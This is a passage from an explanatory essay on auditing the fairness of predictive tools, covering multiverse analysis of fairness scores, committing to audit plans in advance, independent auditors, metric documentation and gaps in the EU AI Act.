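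None of this requires bad intentions. A developer who sees an alarming result may look for a mistake in the data, find one, correct it and stop. The same developer might not have looked if the first result had been good.

### One model with 28 scores

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much such choices can matter. They used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which a researcher lists every reasonable way of doing an analysis and runs all the combinations. Their models used American census data to predict which low-income people had public health insurance. To measure fairness, they compared racial groups on the share of insured people a model correctly identified and on its false positive rate, then used the larger of the two gaps. A score of 0 means no gap, and 1 is the largest possible.

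They first varied nine design choices, including the type of model, the grouping of ages and incomes, and the cutoff for a positive prediction. This produced 61,440 combinations, with fairness scores from 0 to 1. Fairness correlated only weakly with predictive performance (about 0.15), so many models performed about equally well but differed greatly in fairness. The most important choice was how developers divided the records into training and test data, which few people would regard as an ethical decision. It explained 37.5% of the variation in fairness by itself, and another 31.3% through its interaction with the cutoff.

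They then kept each model fixed and varied only how they tested it. They compared each racial group separately or merged all minorities into one, kept small groups in the test or left them out, and used either everyone's records or one of six subsets, such as residents of San Francisco. This gave 28 ways to evaluate the same model. The best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart for 94.51% of the models and covered the whole range from 0 to 1 for 5.8%.

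Simson and colleagues tested one model with a typical amount of variation. It scored 0.64 when the test included everyone and treated the groups separately, but only 0.02 when they merged the minority groups. A vendor could publish the 0.02 without reporting any false numbers.

But the high scores aren't necessarily accurate. The metric takes the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the training records. If the test data for one city contain only three people from a group, the model can easily find all of them or none, creating a very large gap by chance. Leaving out the smallest groups roughly halved the typical model's score. Because merging groups can hide a real disparity and comparing tiny groups can produce a false one, the auditor should publish both comparisons, with the size of each group and the margin of error.

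Some of the 28 evaluations are also hard to defend. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out minorities, but say they included it as an option because such practices are common in published research. They studied only one prediction task and don't claim that the same choices matter most elsewhere. So the 94.51% shows how far a determined manipulator could go with these data, but is little evidence of how far a typical auditor strays.

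### Fixing the choice in advance

The obvious remedy is to make these choices before anyone sees the results. Huang and Hooker want auditors to specify the fairness criterion, the groups, the legitimate reasons for a difference, the outcome, the tolerance, the formula for sampling error, the scope of the test and the sample. The auditor would then request all the quotes within a short time, record the model version, and store the data with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes.

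Committing to a plan in advance stops people from choosing metrics and bands after the fact, but a vendor that already knows its tool's weaknesses can choose a metric that avoids them. The office should therefore write the plan, or at least approve it. A fixed plan can also miss problems it wasn't designed to detect. If Amsterdam had planned to test only for nationality, it would have learned nothing about parents, even if it had followed the plan perfectly. Auditors should be free to look for other problems as long as they report those checks separately.

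The office can commit to its bands in advance and still follow Lindblom's advice to look at real options before setting limits. To do this, it randomly divides its past claims into two samples. It uses the first to compare tools, see the trade-offs and choose its bands. It then publishes the bands and tests the chosen tool on the second sample, which neither the office nor the vendor has used.

A multiverse analysis can limit the remaining room for manipulation. Testing one finished model in 28 ways takes little computing. Even for the design choices, a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most important choices. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing all the results and warn against using the method to search for the most favourable test. Someone still has to decide which analyses count as reasonable, so a vendor could fill the list with lenient ones.

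### Hidden checks and outside auditors

Keeping an audit's sample secret stops a vendor from adjusting its tool to fit the sample, but secrecy has a poor reputation in computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. They accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection because it creates a false sense of security and keeps outsiders from finding faults.

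A secret sample is acceptable as long as everything else about the audit is public, because the audit still works if the vendor has read the whole plan. Secret metrics would be worse, because the vendor couldn't know what to improve.

The office could also rotate its checks to save money. If it tests three of its ten bands each year, drawn at random, it has a 30% chance of testing a given band in any year and a 66% chance of testing it at least once in three years. That may be enough for a band that covers a minor problem, but if a band protects people from losing their income, the office should test it every year.

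Outside auditors help only if they are independent. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the organisation hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and charities, who work without being hired by it. An external auditor may hope for another contract, which makes it less independent. The EU's Digital Services Act limits this problem by barring an auditor from checking the same large online platform for more than ten consecutive years, but the two could still grow too close in that time.

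Cen and Alur argue that an auditor should at least be able to submit any input and see the tool's output, without having to inspect its code. The auditor can then test claims that the vendor never selected. This access is enough to compare selection rates if the auditor knows what the real applicants look like, but to compare false positive rates, the auditor also has to find out which claims were correct. In either case, the auditor needs some assurance that the version under test is the one the office uses.

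### A record of the reasons

Dai and Xiao propose a document called a Metric Provenance Sheet. It would explain what each metric measures, what its limits are, and whose values it reflects or leaves out. They model it on existing documents that describe AI models and datasets. For the gap in false positive rates, the benefits office might write this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does it measure? | The difference between the districts in the share of correct claims flagged |
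| What does it miss? | The length of delays, and differences between people in the same district |
| Whose concerns does it reflect? | Claimants with correct claims |
| Whose does it leave out? | Taxpayers who pay for undetected errors |
| What is the band, and why? | At most 2 points, because the emergency fund can support 200 extra claimants a month |
| Who chose it, and when? | The head of the office, after a public meeting and before the test |

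The last two rows go beyond Dai and Xiao's description, but the sheet would be much less useful without them. They give a reason for the 2-point band, so a reader can dispute the size of the emergency fund, which she couldn't do from the number alone. If the office later widens the band to 5 points, she can ask why the original reason no longer applies.

Dai and Xiao haven't tested the idea. A vendor can also always invent a plausible reason for choosing a metric that suits it. The sheet is most likely to prevent manipulation if the office publishes it before the test and an outsider compares it with the final report.

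### What the EU AI Act leaves open

European law will make part of this compulsory. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk AI systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. High-risk uses include decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

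The requirement makes it harder to choose a metric after a bad result, but it doesn't specify how wide a band may be. Cen and Alur explain that either the provider or an independent body assesses compliance, depending on the system and the available technical standards. A provider may therefore both choose the threshold and judge whether its own product meets it.

Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, object that regulators demand fairness without saying which kind. They note that the Act calls for privacy, accuracy, consistency, comprehensibility and protection against bias, but its 144 pages set no minimum requirements or priorities among them. They imagine a court choosing between three tools that predict which defendants are dangerous. The first is fairly accurate but overestimates the risk for Black and male defendants more often. The second has no such bias but makes slightly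 more mistakes for everyone. The third is as accurate as the first and as unbiased as the second, but needs more sensitive personal data. None of the official frameworks they examined specifies which tool the court should choose.

Bambauer and Zarsky argue that regulators then criticise whichever flaw they notice. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* cited, as an example of discrimination, a lender that charged graduates of historically Black colleges more to refinance student loans. The example was based on a test with three fictional applicants, one each from Howard University, New Mexico State University and New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that these universities also differ in their students' test scores and later earnings, and that the Blueprint doesn't explain which differences may justify a higher price, so a lender can't tell from this example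 what it should do.

They propose that if the law sets no priorities, a tool should count as "fair enough" when its developers have made the trade-offs consciously and carefully. But they think regulators should step in if a developer could reduce bias without making anything else worse, as in the hospital case.

Bambauer and Zarsky are right that a company deserves to know the rules in advance, but their standard leaves the choice to developers, who don't bear the harm. A vendor could consider every trade-off carefully and still accept a 10-point gap to make its tool more profitable. Legislators can't set one band width for every system, because the right width depends on what happens to a person who is flagged. But they could set outer limits for the most serious harms, such as detention or the loss of all income, and require offices to publish their reasons for any band they choose within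 those limits. An office would then know what it must not do, and a claimant could challenge the band it chose.
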